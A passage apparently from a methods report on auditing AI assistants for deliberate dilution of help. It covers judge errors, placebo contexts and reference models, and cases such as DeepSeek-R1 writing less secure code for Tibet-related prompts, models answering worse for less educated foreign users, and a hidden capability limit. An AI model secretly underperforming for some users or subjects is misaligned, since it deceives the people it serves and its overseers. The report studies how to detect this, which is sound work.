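
The smallest loss the researchers call significant is 0.3 points, in a compressed 70-billion-parameter model tested on 20,282 questions. They combined the benchmarks in three ways, which gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, and flagged a model if any of the three was below 0.05. Correcting for the three tests would raise the smallest p-value to 0.075, above that cutoff. By their power formula, a one-sided test of this size detects such a loss only about two times in three. A 0.79-point loss in a smaller model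 was much clearer, with a p-value below 0.0001 in the pooled test.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest leaving out questions whose outcome never changes. A model answered 12,032 questions ten times each and got 5,604 of them right every time or wrong every time. Removing these nearly halved the test but kept 86% and 89% of the changed results in two compressed models. An auditor can save money by removing tasks that the assistant always fails. Removing tasks that it always solves is riskier, because deliberate dilution could make it fail them.

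### Judges that make mistakes

The table of sample sizes assumes that the judge's win rate equals the true win rate. Suppose the control answer is better in 60% of pairs, but the judge picks the better answer only 75% of the time. The judge then picks the control answer in 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 55% of pairs, so the audit needs 783 pairs instead of 194.

If the judge is equally accurate whichever answer is better, its errors shrink the win rate's distance from 50% to 2a − 1 times its true value, where a is the judge's accuracy.

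| Judge's accuracy | Observed win rate when the true rate is 60% | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 194 |
| 90% | 58% | 305 |
| 75% | 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 52% | 4,904 |

The judge's accuracy has to be measured on pairs of responses as close in helpfulness as those in the audit. Position effects also shrink the win rate, as the section on position bias explains. If the expected win rate comes from a pilot with the same judge, the auditor shouldn't apply this correction, because the pilot's win rate already reflects the judge's mistakes.

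### Dilution that affects only some prompts

Suppose a classifier triggers the dilution on only one test prompt in five, and the control answer wins 75% of those pairs and 50% of the rest. The overall win rate is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 50% = 55%, and the audit again needs 783 pairs. An auditor who knew which prompts were affected could test only those and would need just 29 pairs.

Unaffected pairs add noise and no signal, so choosing prompts that are likely to be affected reduces the number of pairs needed far more than any refinement of the statistics. If 0.03% of traffic is affected, the rate Anthropic gave for Fable 5, an audit that samples traffic at random would need about 87 million pairs even if the control answer won every affected pair.

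The auditor may not know which prompts are affected but can often group them by topic. Suppose there are five topics of equal size and all the affected prompts are in one of them. Testing each topic separately at an error rate of 1% keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%. Each topic then needs 44 pairs to detect a win rate of 75%, for a total of 220 pairs instead of the 783 needed to test all the topics together.

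Whether to test each topic separately or pool them depends on how evenly the gap is spread across topics. If every topic had a win rate of 55%, the same 220 pairs would produce an alarm in at least one topic only 13% of the time, but a pooled test would detect the gap 32% of the time. In simulations by Kübler and colleagues, pooling worked best when a loss affected all benchmarks, and a test based on the largest drop worked best when it affected only one. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values from separate tests, was a compromise between the two. An auditor who expects a classifier to be causing the gap should plan for it to be uneven across topics.

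### Testing many contexts

An auditor without a particular suspicion may want to test many contexts, such as different professions, employers and political causes. If 120 contexts all get equally good help, testing each at the 5% level will produce about six false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for flagging a gap from 1.96 to 3.53 standard errors. Detecting a win rate of 55% in one context then requires about 1,900 pairs instead of 783, and testing all 120 contexts requires about 229,000 pairs.

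Screening in two stages is cheaper:

1. **Screen every context.** Judge 400 pairs in each, 48,000 in all, and keep the contexts where the control answer wins at least 52.5%. About 19 of the 120 will pass by chance. A context with a true win rate of 55% passes 84% of the time.
2. **Test the survivors on new prompts.** If 20 contexts remain, the Bonferroni correction only has to allow for 20 tests. With 2,172 new pairs in each, the test detects a 55% win rate 95% of the time.

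Together, the two stages use about 91,000 pairs and have about 80% power. The second stage needs new answers, because the auditor chose its contexts for their high win rates in the first stage.

Checking the results as they arrive also raises the risk of a false alarm if the auditor stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, because each check is another chance for random variation to produce such a value. Tests that remain valid however often the auditor checks use a stricter threshold. In Kotawala's analysis of 12,032 questions, such a test needed 2.15 times as many questions as one with a single planned check.

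### What human labels add

People can judge a random sample of the pairs while the LLM judges all of them. A method called prediction-powered inference takes the LLM's average verdict over all pairs and corrects it by the average difference between the human and LLM verdicts on the sample. A refined version, PPI++, gives the LLM verdicts less weight when they agree poorly with the human ones.

Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that the combination is worth:

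effective labels = L / [1 − ρ² × (1 − L/N)]

Here L is the number of human-labelled pairs, N is the total number of pairs and ρ is the correlation between the human and LLM verdicts. With 100 labels among 1,000 pairs and ρ² = 0.4, the result is 100/0.64, or 156. In Arawjo's simulations, using a judge with ρ² = 0.4 was equivalent to having about one and a half times as many human labels, and below 0.2 the judge was hardly worth using. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labelled items per condition. In a paired design, people have to label both answers to each sampled question. Tuning the judge on the labelled sample would make that sample understate the judge's errors, so the auditor must tune it on other data.

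Suppose again that the control answer is truly better in 60% of pairs. People who always recognise the better answer would need to judge 194 pairs to detect the gap. The LLM judge with 75% accuracy could detect it on its own with 783 pairs. Its ρ² is about 0.24, so if it judges 1,000 pairs, people still need to label about 155 of them, only about 40 fewer than without the judge.

Real savings can be smaller still. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared versions of AI agents by their results on the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, 80 labelled pairs gave an interval 14.9 points wide, and adding the judges' verdicts narrowed it to 14.2. Two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ. The judges' verdicts correlated with the true outcomes at 0.31 for single results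 but only 0.21 for differences between versions. An auditor should therefore use the correlation for differences in the formula.

Li also calculates that when outcomes differ on 25% of tasks, detecting a 5-point difference takes 778 labelled pairs without a judge. Using a judge with a correlation of 0.46, the typical value for the web agents in the study, reduces that to 613. Li's judges graded each result separately, and a judge that sees both answers may do better on close pairs.

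### Judge errors that differ between conditions

The main reason to pay for human labels is that the judge may make different mistakes in the two conditions. These errors can move the win rate in either direction, and adding pairs doesn't correct them.

Suppose each condition's answer is better in half the pairs. The judge picks the control answer in 80% of the pairs where it is better, but picks the test answer in only 70% of the pairs where that is better, perhaps because the test answers have a plainer style. The control answer then wins 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 55% of pairs, even though there is no gap. If the two accuracies are reversed and the control answer is better in 60% of pairs, it wins 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 50%, so the win rate does not reveal the dilution. The judge's overall accuracy is close to 75% in both cases.

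Li found that an LLM judge disagreed with the success check in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 9 points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the benchmark's check of the final database. But the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better, with an interval of 11.8 to 24.1 points. Under the shop's policy, agents were not allowed to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and nearly a third of the judge's explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited it. The database check didn't cover the rule, but the judge's instructions included checking whether the agent had followed the policy, so the judge wasn't necessarily wrong. It was measuring something different. A paired audit has the same problem if its rubric penalises a harmless habit that is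 more common in one condition.

On the programming tasks, the judges accepted failed solutions from the stronger half of the 35 agents 21 to 26 points more often than failed solutions from the weaker half. Li could not establish the cause, but the gap is a reason for caution in an audit, where a diluted answer from a strong assistant may also look convincing.

A judge that agrees closely with people can still produce false alarms. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings from 1 to 5, biased judges produced the most false alarms when their agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call almost perfect. A judge with little random error gives a precise average, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with an agreement of 0.81 (corrected for chance) could still produce false alarms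 about 37% of the time.

In another of Arawjo's examples, which uses synthetic data, a new writing style improved answers by 1.5 points out of 25 but made them shorter. The judge favoured length, so it missed this gap and scored the new style 0.08 points lower than the old one. Correcting the scores with 15 human-labelled items per condition gave an estimated improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32, and didn't require the auditor to know that length was the cause.

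Correcting an audit with judge error rates measured earlier can make its result less accurate. Li calibrated judges on one version of a programming agent and applied the correction to the next. The corrected result was worse than the uncorrected one in 59 of 60 comparisons, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Correcting for a 75% accurate judge doubles the result's distance from 50%, including any bias. In the first example above, it would turn the false 55% into a false 60%. Planted pairs show what a judge can detect, but a correction for uneven errors needs human labels on the audit's own answers, from both conditions.

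### Stating a negative result as an upper bound

An assistant may still be diluting its answers when a test finds no significant gap. Kübler and colleagues note that a model that barely passes their test may still be slightly worse. Auditors learn more by asking how large a gap the data rule out.

An equivalence test answers it. Before the audit, the auditor sets a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, such as a win rate of 55%. The test then reverses the usual burden of proof. It assumes that the true win rate is at least 55% or at most 45%, and the audit has to provide evidence against both. This amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%. (The interval is 90% because each side has its own test with a 5% error rate.)

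Suppose the control answer wins 510 of 1,000 pairs. The standard error is 1.6 points, and the 90% interval runs from 48.4% to 53.6%. This shows equivalence within 5 points but not within 3, because the interval extends above 53%. An auditor who is only concerned about worse help can simply report with 95% confidence that the win rate is below 53.6%.

Equivalence tests require a separate sample size calculation. If the true win rate is exactly 50%, showing with 80% power that it lies between 45% and 55% requires about 860 pairs. Showing that it lies between 48% and 52% requires about 5,350. For checklist totals, the confidence interval is calculated from Miller's standard error, which is the standard deviation of the paired differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. With 197 questions, a standard deviation of 1.5 items and an observed loss of 0.05 items, the upper limit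 on the loss is 0.23 items.

Agents often finish a task with a message describing their work. Li expected judges to accept more failed solutions when shown this message, but in a randomised experiment with three judges, acceptance changed by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points. The upper limits of the intervals were 1.0, 1.7 and 3.5 points, so Li concludes that a large average effect is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

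The true gap can be larger than a bound on the judge's win rate suggests. If the judge in the example with 1,000 pairs is 75% accurate, an observed rate of 53.6% corresponds to a true rate of 57.2%. If the dilution also affects only one prompt in five, the control answer could be better on 86% of the affected prompts without the observed rate exceeding the bound. The auditor should therefore state the bound together with the judge's accuracy and the share of prompts assumed to be affected.

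These conversions still assume that the judge's errors are the same in both conditions. Correcting the win rate with human labels avoids that assumption, as long as the auditor chooses the labelled pairs at random and the labellers don't know which condition each answer came from. With 155 human labels among the 1,000 pairs and a corrected win rate of 51%, the upper limit would be about 57%, which is no tighter than the converted bound.

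## Separating deliberate dilution from other causes of a gap

A reliable gap shows that the assistant treats the two conditions differently, but not that anybody intended it to. At least five causes other than deliberate dilution can produce the same win rate. In the running example, one script supplies data for pretraining a language model, and the matching script supplies data for a model of river levels.

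| Other cause | How it could arise in the example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate adaptation | The assistant assumes that someone who trains language models needs less explanation | A cue that leaves the best answer unchanged |
| Harder task | Real pretraining scripts run on many machines and have more ways to fail | A reference assistant that gets the same prompts |
| Learned association | The training data contained worse code about this subject | Placebo contexts |
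| Partial refusal | The assistant declines some test prompts, and the rest are an unusual selection | A separate count of refusals, and comparisons within each task |
| Unannounced product change | The company updates its software between the control answers and the test answers | Interleaved runs |

The first control is to write prompts in which the cue is irrelevant, meaning that it has no bearing on the right answer, like the purpose of the script. Some adaptation may still be reasonable. For example, an expert may not need to be told what a queue is. The auditor should decide in advance which rubric items may vary with the reader. A gap only in the explanations could be adaptation, but a gap in whether the code runs could not.

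Interleaving means sending the two prompts of a pair within minutes of each other, in random order. Without it, an auditor might collect 1,000 control answers in one week and 1,000 test answers in the next. If an update between the two weeks makes all later answers worse by a gap of 0.2, the control condition wins 55% of the pairs. This win rate is 3.2 standard errors above 50%, even though the assistant never treated the conditions differently. With interleaving, both answers in nearly every pair come from the same version of the assistant, and the expected win rate is 50%.

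### Placebo contexts

A placebo context is an irrelevant change to the prompt that should not trigger dilution. It shows how much the answers vary when any detail changes. An auditor who suspects that a mention of Tibet makes code worse could also test prompts that mention Norway, Bhutan or any of a dozen other places instead.

Suppose an auditor compares a suspected context and 20 placebo contexts with the plain prompt, using 400 pairs for each context. The plain prompt wins 57% of the pairs against the suspected context, which is 2.8 standard errors above 50%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. But it also wins 52% of the pairs against the average placebo, because any extra detail distracts the assistant a little. Its win rates against the individual placebos have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, more than the 2.5 that sampling alone would produce. The result for the suspected context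 is therefore unremarkable, at only (57 − 52) / 3.5 = 1.4 standard deviations above the placebo average.

A simpler test is to rank the gaps. If the suspected context is no different from 20 placebo contexts, it has a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of showing the largest gap.

The choice of placebo determines which other cause the test can rule out. Naming Norway measures the effect of naming any place. Naming Bhutan, a small mountain country, better tests whether the model has simply seen little good code from remote regions. Naming a group that most people dislike, but that the developer has no political reason to hinder, would show whether the model writes worse code for anyone with a bad reputation. A commenter under Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* suggested about the easiest placebo to run, which is to tell the model that you belong to the Monty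 Python film crew and see whether it wastes its reasoning on that instead.

### A reference assistant

Placebos can't show whether the test prompts are harder. For that, the auditor sends both sets of prompts to a second assistant that has no known reason to dilute its help, and subtracts its gap from the first. Economists call this a difference in differences:

excess gap = gap in the audited assistant − gap in the reference assistant

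If the control answers win 58% of the pairs for the audited assistant and 54% for the reference, the gaps in log-odds are 0.32 and 0.16. About half of the audited assistant's gap is then probably due to the prompts, and its excess over the reference is 0.16.

Subtracting one gap from the other gives a less precise estimate, because both gaps contain random error. With 1,000 pairs for each assistant, the excess gap has a standard error of 0.09 and is 1.8 standard errors from zero, whereas the original gap of 0.32 is five standard errors from zero. To measure the excess as precisely as a single gap, the auditor needs twice as many pairs from each assistant, or four times the total needed for a single gap.

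Subtracting a reference assistant's gap also assumes that the harder prompts would reduce both assistants' helpfulness by the same amount. A stronger model may answer them just as well as the easier ones, and a reference could have a similar restriction, which the subtraction would hide. Using several references from different developers reduces both risks.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, build a whole method on reference models. They look for rules that a provider has built into its model to serve its own interests, such as political censorship. An LLM judge rates each answer on a scale that runs from factual objectivity to explicit censorship, and the deviation on each question is

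deviation = target model's score − median score of the other models

The method then tests whether the model's median deviation over all questions is larger than that of the other models. It excludes the two judge models from the comparison set, since a judge may favour its own answers. In the China case, eight systems were asked 100 questions on sensitive topics. DeepSeek-R1 was included twice, once through its Chinese developer's own service and once on Amazon's servers. This pairing is useful in auditing any model with public weights, because a deviation that appears only on the developer's service probably comes from the surrounding software.

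Arbabi and Kerschbaum state that they detect relative deviation, not intention. A model can stand out because its developer intended it to, or because the other developers' data had a different slant.

### When the subject itself is the trigger

An auditor can easily change the purpose of the data-loading script because it has nothing to do with the fault. But the Fable 5 safeguard was aimed at the development of frontier language models, and an auditor can't remove pretraining from a request to design a pretraining pipeline without changing the task. Asking for a pipeline that processes satellite images instead changes both the subject and the task. A worse answer about pretraining may then mean only that pretraining is harder, or that good public material about it is scarcer.

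An auditor can test whether the subject of a request affects the help given by hiding the subject and keeping the task the same. The auditor renames the functions and variables in a pretraining script and removes the comments, so that it looks like generic data processing but works identically. The disguised script is the control prompt and the recognisable one is the test prompt. Hiding information normally makes an answer worse or leaves it unchanged. If the answer gets better, the difficulty of the task can't be the reason, and something about the recognisable subject is reducing the help, though this could be a learned association rather than deliberate dilution. If the answer doesn't get better, the result is harder to interpret, because losing the context may harm the answer as much as dilution does. The auditor can estimate the effect of losing context by disguising ordinary scripts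 in the same way. A developer may regard disguised prompts as an attempt to get round a safeguard, so the auditor should read the terms of service first.

Another option is a series of prompts that approach the sensitive subject in small steps, from training a spam filter on one computer to training a large language model on thousands. Each step needs its own pairs. The gap should grow gradually if difficulty causes it, and jump if a classifier with a fixed threshold triggers the dilution. Classifiers make mistakes near their thresholds, so the jump will be blurred in practice. Difficulty may also cause a jump at the step where the task first requires several machines.

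If neither approach is possible, the auditor has to rely on reference assistants and can conclude only that the assistant is unusually weak on this subject compared with its general ability. Uneven training would also produce this weakness.

### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) comes close to a paired audit with irrelevant cues. CrowdStrike is a security vendor with a commercial interest in readers worrying about insecure code, and the article ends by inviting them to try its products. Its researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released with public weights in January 2025.

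The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten security categories, such as cryptography and database access. The system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request, described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. They then added phrases to it, for instance that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They tested 121 versions of the system prompt with every task and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. An LLM judge scored the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

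Without any added phrase, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the rise of 8.2 percentage points is a relative increase of 43%.

Part of that increase may have nothing to do with Tibet. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which summarises an earlier Washington Post report on the same research, 22.8% of the answers were flawed when the request was for an industrial control system. If both reports counted flaws in the same way, that rate is the fairer baseline, and the industrial setting accounts for 3.8 points of the increase and Tibet for 4.4.

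Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed answers and 22.8% is 57. If we treat the answers as independent, the 4.4-point difference has a standard error of 3.9 points and could easily be chance. Even the full 8.2-point gap is only 2.2 standard errors, well short of the 3.53 needed when an auditor tests 120 contexts. These figures are rough because both conditions use the same 50 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise.

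CrowdStrike probably has much stronger data than this. Its list contains 13 named organisations, 11 general settings and 8 political or geographical additions. These would produce the total of 121 if each organisation was used alone and each general setting (or none) was combined with each addition (or none), giving 13 + 12 × 9. In that case, Tibet appeared in 12 settings with 3,000 answers, and the difference between their average and that of the same 12 settings without Tibet would have a standard error of about 1 point. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it gives neither these averages nor the statistical test.

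The design also used a retail company, a car maker and "based in the USA" as placebos. These should all be harmless, so their results would show how far an irrelevant phrase usually moves the flaw rate, but the article doesn't report them. It gives baseline flaw rates for two Western models but not their rates with the political phrases, so readers can't calculate a difference in differences. It also mentions a smaller model whose biases were often more extreme, which DeepSeek made by training a version of Llama on R1's answers. A model that learned from the audited assistant may be a poor reference because it may have learned the gap as well.

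A CrowdStrike employee checked the judge by scoring 85 randomly chosen answers. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, which means it made about eight errors. That is good enough if the error rates are the same in every context. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 9% of secure answers and misses 9% of vulnerable ones. The true rates behind 19% and 27.2% would then be about 12% and 22%, so the judge would understate the gap. But if it wrongly flagged 18% of the secure Tibet answers and 9% of the others, it would produce the whole gap from equally secure code. The check can't exclude this because 85 answers is less than one per context on average. The article doesn't mention hiding the political phrase from the judge, and R1's code could have contained it anyway.

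Refusals can also create a gap, because the remaining answers may not be typical. R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Suppose half the tasks are risky, with 30% flawed answers, and half are simple, with 8%, for an average of 19%. If the model refuses 20% of the risky tasks and 70% of the simple ones, it refuses 45% overall, and the flaw rate among its remaining answers rises to 24% without any answer getting worse. Comparing flaw rates task by task and then averaging them would remove this effect.

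In a second experiment, CrowdStrike asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur group. Every version had severe vulnerabilities, and 35% stored passwords insecurely or without protection. Versions for a football fan club had some flaws, but "by no means as severe". The fan club is a sensible control, but the article gives no figures for it.

The study is reasonable evidence that R1 writes less secure code in some politically sensitive contexts, though the size of the effect is uncertain and the Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. The researchers ran the raw model themselves, so neither a filter in DeepSeek's app nor an unannounced update can explain the effect, and the cause is probably in the model's weights.

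The report that Slashdot quotes lists three possible causes of the pattern in the weights: DeepSeek may be sabotaging the code under government orders, the training data from regions such as Tibet may be worse, or the model may infer by itself that rebels should get flawed code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to decide but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour has bad effects elsewhere. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things in general.

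The highest flaw rate in the press reports, 42.1%, occurred when the user of the industrial control system was the Islamic State. This fits the explanation fairly well, because any model will have learned bad associations with that group, whatever its developer's politics. But deliberate sabotage of enemies would also explain the result. R1 also refused 61% of those requests, so the flaw rate covers only the minority that it answered.

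The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, read more into the findings. Its policy brief, FDD (2025), said that R1's efficacy "declined dramatically" and presented the result as part of a threat of adversarial influence and espionage. Lawfare repeated CrowdStrike's doubts about deliberate training. R1's weights are public, so anyone can rerun the tasks with better placebos, which would be more useful than reinterpreting the same two percentages.

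### User traits and answer keys

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, avoided the problems of a judge by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. They put a short biography of the user before each question and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. The questions came from SciQ, which contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Each answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal. Legitimate adaptation to a less educated user may justify a simpler explanation, but it hardly justifies a wrong answer to a science question.

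In one experiment, the biographies in each pair differed only in education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SciQ.

| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

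Claude 3 Opus scored 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than for the educated one, but only 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the educated one. GPT-4's scores barely dropped on the same prompts, so the questions had not become harder. Neither chance nor the task can plausibly explain this difference in treatment.

The control condition needs a biography as well, as results from Llama 3 show. Compared with no biography, its accuracy fell 14 points when the biography described a less educated American and 21 points when it described a highly educated one. Most of the loss came from adding any biography at all. Comparing only the less educated user with a control that had no biography would have made that loss look like discrimination by education.

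A single biography is also an unreliable proxy for a group. In another experiment, which adapted biographies from real doctoral students, Llama 3 scored 89% and 90% for the two highly educated Americans, compared with 67% for the generated biography above. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no systematic difference between human-written and generated biographies, but the difference here is more than 20 points. An auditor should write several biographies per condition and treat each as one draw, or the result may depend on incidental details such as a person's hobbies.

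Claude 3 Opus also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The accuracy figures include refused questions in the total, so refusals explain some of the 25.5 lost points, but probably not most of them. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* describes a case in which Claude declined to discuss nuclear bombs with a less educated user from Russia but answered the same question for a highly educated one. In other cases, Claude told the less educated user that it couldn't give a confident answer, although it answered correctly for others. These refusals are visible, but the stated reason is misleading, so an audit should record both.

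Nobody has shown that a developer intended these gaps. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect the gaps come from biased training data and from training on human ratings, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. The three models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

### Prompt framing and paid tiers

The twin prompts in *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) are less well matched. Scherr collected 1,320 answers to health questions from three OpenAI models on a single day, which rules out most product changes as a cause of the gap. Half of the questions mentioned a social media influencer. Scherr measured the answers with text formulas and an automatic classifier rather than a judge. Answers to the influencer questions averaged about 17 words longer and 3.7 points lower on the Flesch readability scale,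 where the recommended range for patients is 60 to 80. Scherr concludes that mentioning an influencer "silently degrades" the response.

However, the questions differ in more than the influencer. In the neutral version, the user worries about blood sugar and asks how to manage or prevent diabetes. In the influencer version, an influencer has claimed that a herbal extract can cure it. A good answer has to address that claim, which takes more words and probably longer ones. The neutral question about exercise says that the user doesn't know where to begin, and the influencer version leaves this out. Scherr acknowledges that natural wording took priority over strict matching. The result can't distinguish worse help from a sensible response to a different question. A better placebo would mention an influencer who had said nothing about the subject.

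The effect also differed between models. According to the published coefficients, mentioning an influencer shortened GPT-4o's answers by about 26 words and lengthened those of GPT-5.2-thinking, the paid flagship, by about 51. The stronger model may have corrected the false claims more thoroughly or just rambled, and word count doesn't distinguish between the two.

The comparison between tiers has a different problem, which is that the tiers used different models and were sold that way. GPT-4o, which free users had until February 2026, averaged 227 words and a Flesch score of 26.7, while GPT-5.2-thinking averaged 423 words and a score of 42.8. A weaker free tier is not deliberate dilution unless the company presents it as the full product. Scherr also found higher bias scores for the paid model, but the classifier's six scores, from length bias to religious bias, rose and fell almost together.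 The classifier gave ordinary health advice an average of 0.65 out of 1 for religious bias, so it is unclear what it measured. Scherr treats the scores as associations rather than proof of bias and says that the data can't identify the cause of the differences between tiers.

Unlike a judge, the formulas return the same number every time, but readability is at best one part of helpfulness.

### The Claude Code regressions of spring 2026

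For about six weeks in March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "silently degraded" the tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes:

1. **Less reasoning by default.** On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the tool sometimes thought for so long that it appeared frozen. It announced this in a dialog box and reversed it on April 7.
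2. **A bug in the memory.** From March 26 to April 10, a session that had been idle for over an hour lost the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn. The design had been to clear it once, to save costs.
3. **An instruction to be brief.** On April 16, Anthropic added strict word limits to the system prompt. Programming quality fell, and the company removed them on April 20.

Only the second was a plain bug. In the first, Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in return for speed, and told users so. In the third, it wanted shorter text but not worse code. All three made the help worse, but if the company's account is accurate, none fits the definition of deliberate dilution.

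An auditor could easily have mistaken these changes for dilution. If the control answers came from March 3 and the test answers from March 5, the first change would have affected only the test condition. The idle-session bug is harder to control for because interleaving doesn't prevent it. If the test tasks took longer and the auditor left more of those sessions idle, the test condition would suffer more even when both ran on the same day. Using fresh conversations avoids this problem, but it can't detect faults that appear only in long sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the symptoms varied with when people used the tool and which features they relied on. This pattern could also make outsiders suspect that a company was targeting certain users.

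Comparing the same task through the API and in Claude Code would have helped, since Anthropic says the changes did not affect the API. If the task goes well through the API and badly in Claude Code, the fault is in the tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that apparent declines in a model often turn out to come from its tooling or infrastructure. Anthropic had previously published a post-mortem on three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses.

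Even the company took weeks to find the causes. Its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline from the brevity instruction. It found the instruction's effect by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. An outsider can't remove those lines because the company controls the system prompt.

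### Evidence of intention

A paired audit can make some innocent causes of a gap unlikely, but showing that the gap is deliberate requires internal evidence of the developer's decisions or the model's processing.

Disclosure is the most direct evidence that a gap is deliberate. The Fable 5 card stated the limit's target, methods and purpose, which no number of prompts could have established. Denials are weaker evidence. In the Claude Code post-mortem in April, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than seven weeks later, in June, it released Fable 5 with a deliberate, hidden limit. The statement is compatible with the release if it described past practice, but it was no guide to what Anthropic would do next.

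An auditor can use logs to trace a gap to a decision. With a record of which requests a classifier flagged, an auditor could compare the answers to flagged and unflagged prompts. If only the flagged ones get worse answers, the classifier is very probably the cause, and the written reason for installing it shows its purpose. Dated records of product changes can help trace unintended declines in the same way. With the dates above, somebody who had saved Claude Code's answers could check whether quality fell on March 4 and recovered after April 7.

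A developer, or an auditor with its permission, can use access to the model to test the cause of a gap rather than infer it. They run the same prompts with the suspected mechanism on and off. If the gap disappears when the mechanism is off, the mechanism caused it. Anthropic could do this for Fable 5 because it had the same weights without the safeguards.

For models with public weights, outsiders can do part of this work. CrowdStrike read R1's reasoning, the text it generates before its answer, from cases where it refused to help Falun Gong. The reasoning sometimes described the group as sensitive, noted that helping might be against policy, and then laid out a detailed plan for the code, but the answer was a one-sentence refusal. This shows that R1 had detected the trigger in the cases it refused, but the article quotes no reasoning that includes a plan to write insecure code. Such a plan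 would be much stronger evidence that the model deliberately diluted its help, whatever its developer intended. Finding no such plan would be weaker evidence against deliberate dilution, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what actually drove the answer.

Researchers can also look inside the network. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, another Chinese model. The researchers wrote 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tibet and Falun Gong to measure the feature's causal effect. The same approach could test CrowdStrike's explanation. If suppressing the feature made R1's code for Tibet as secure as its other code, political training would be the likely cause of the gap.

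That would still leave open whether DeepSeek wanted the code to be insecure or merely failed to notice. Its training data and the instructions for rewarding answers could settle this. According to CrowdStrike, Chinese law requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so some of these records may exist but be inaccessible to outside auditors.
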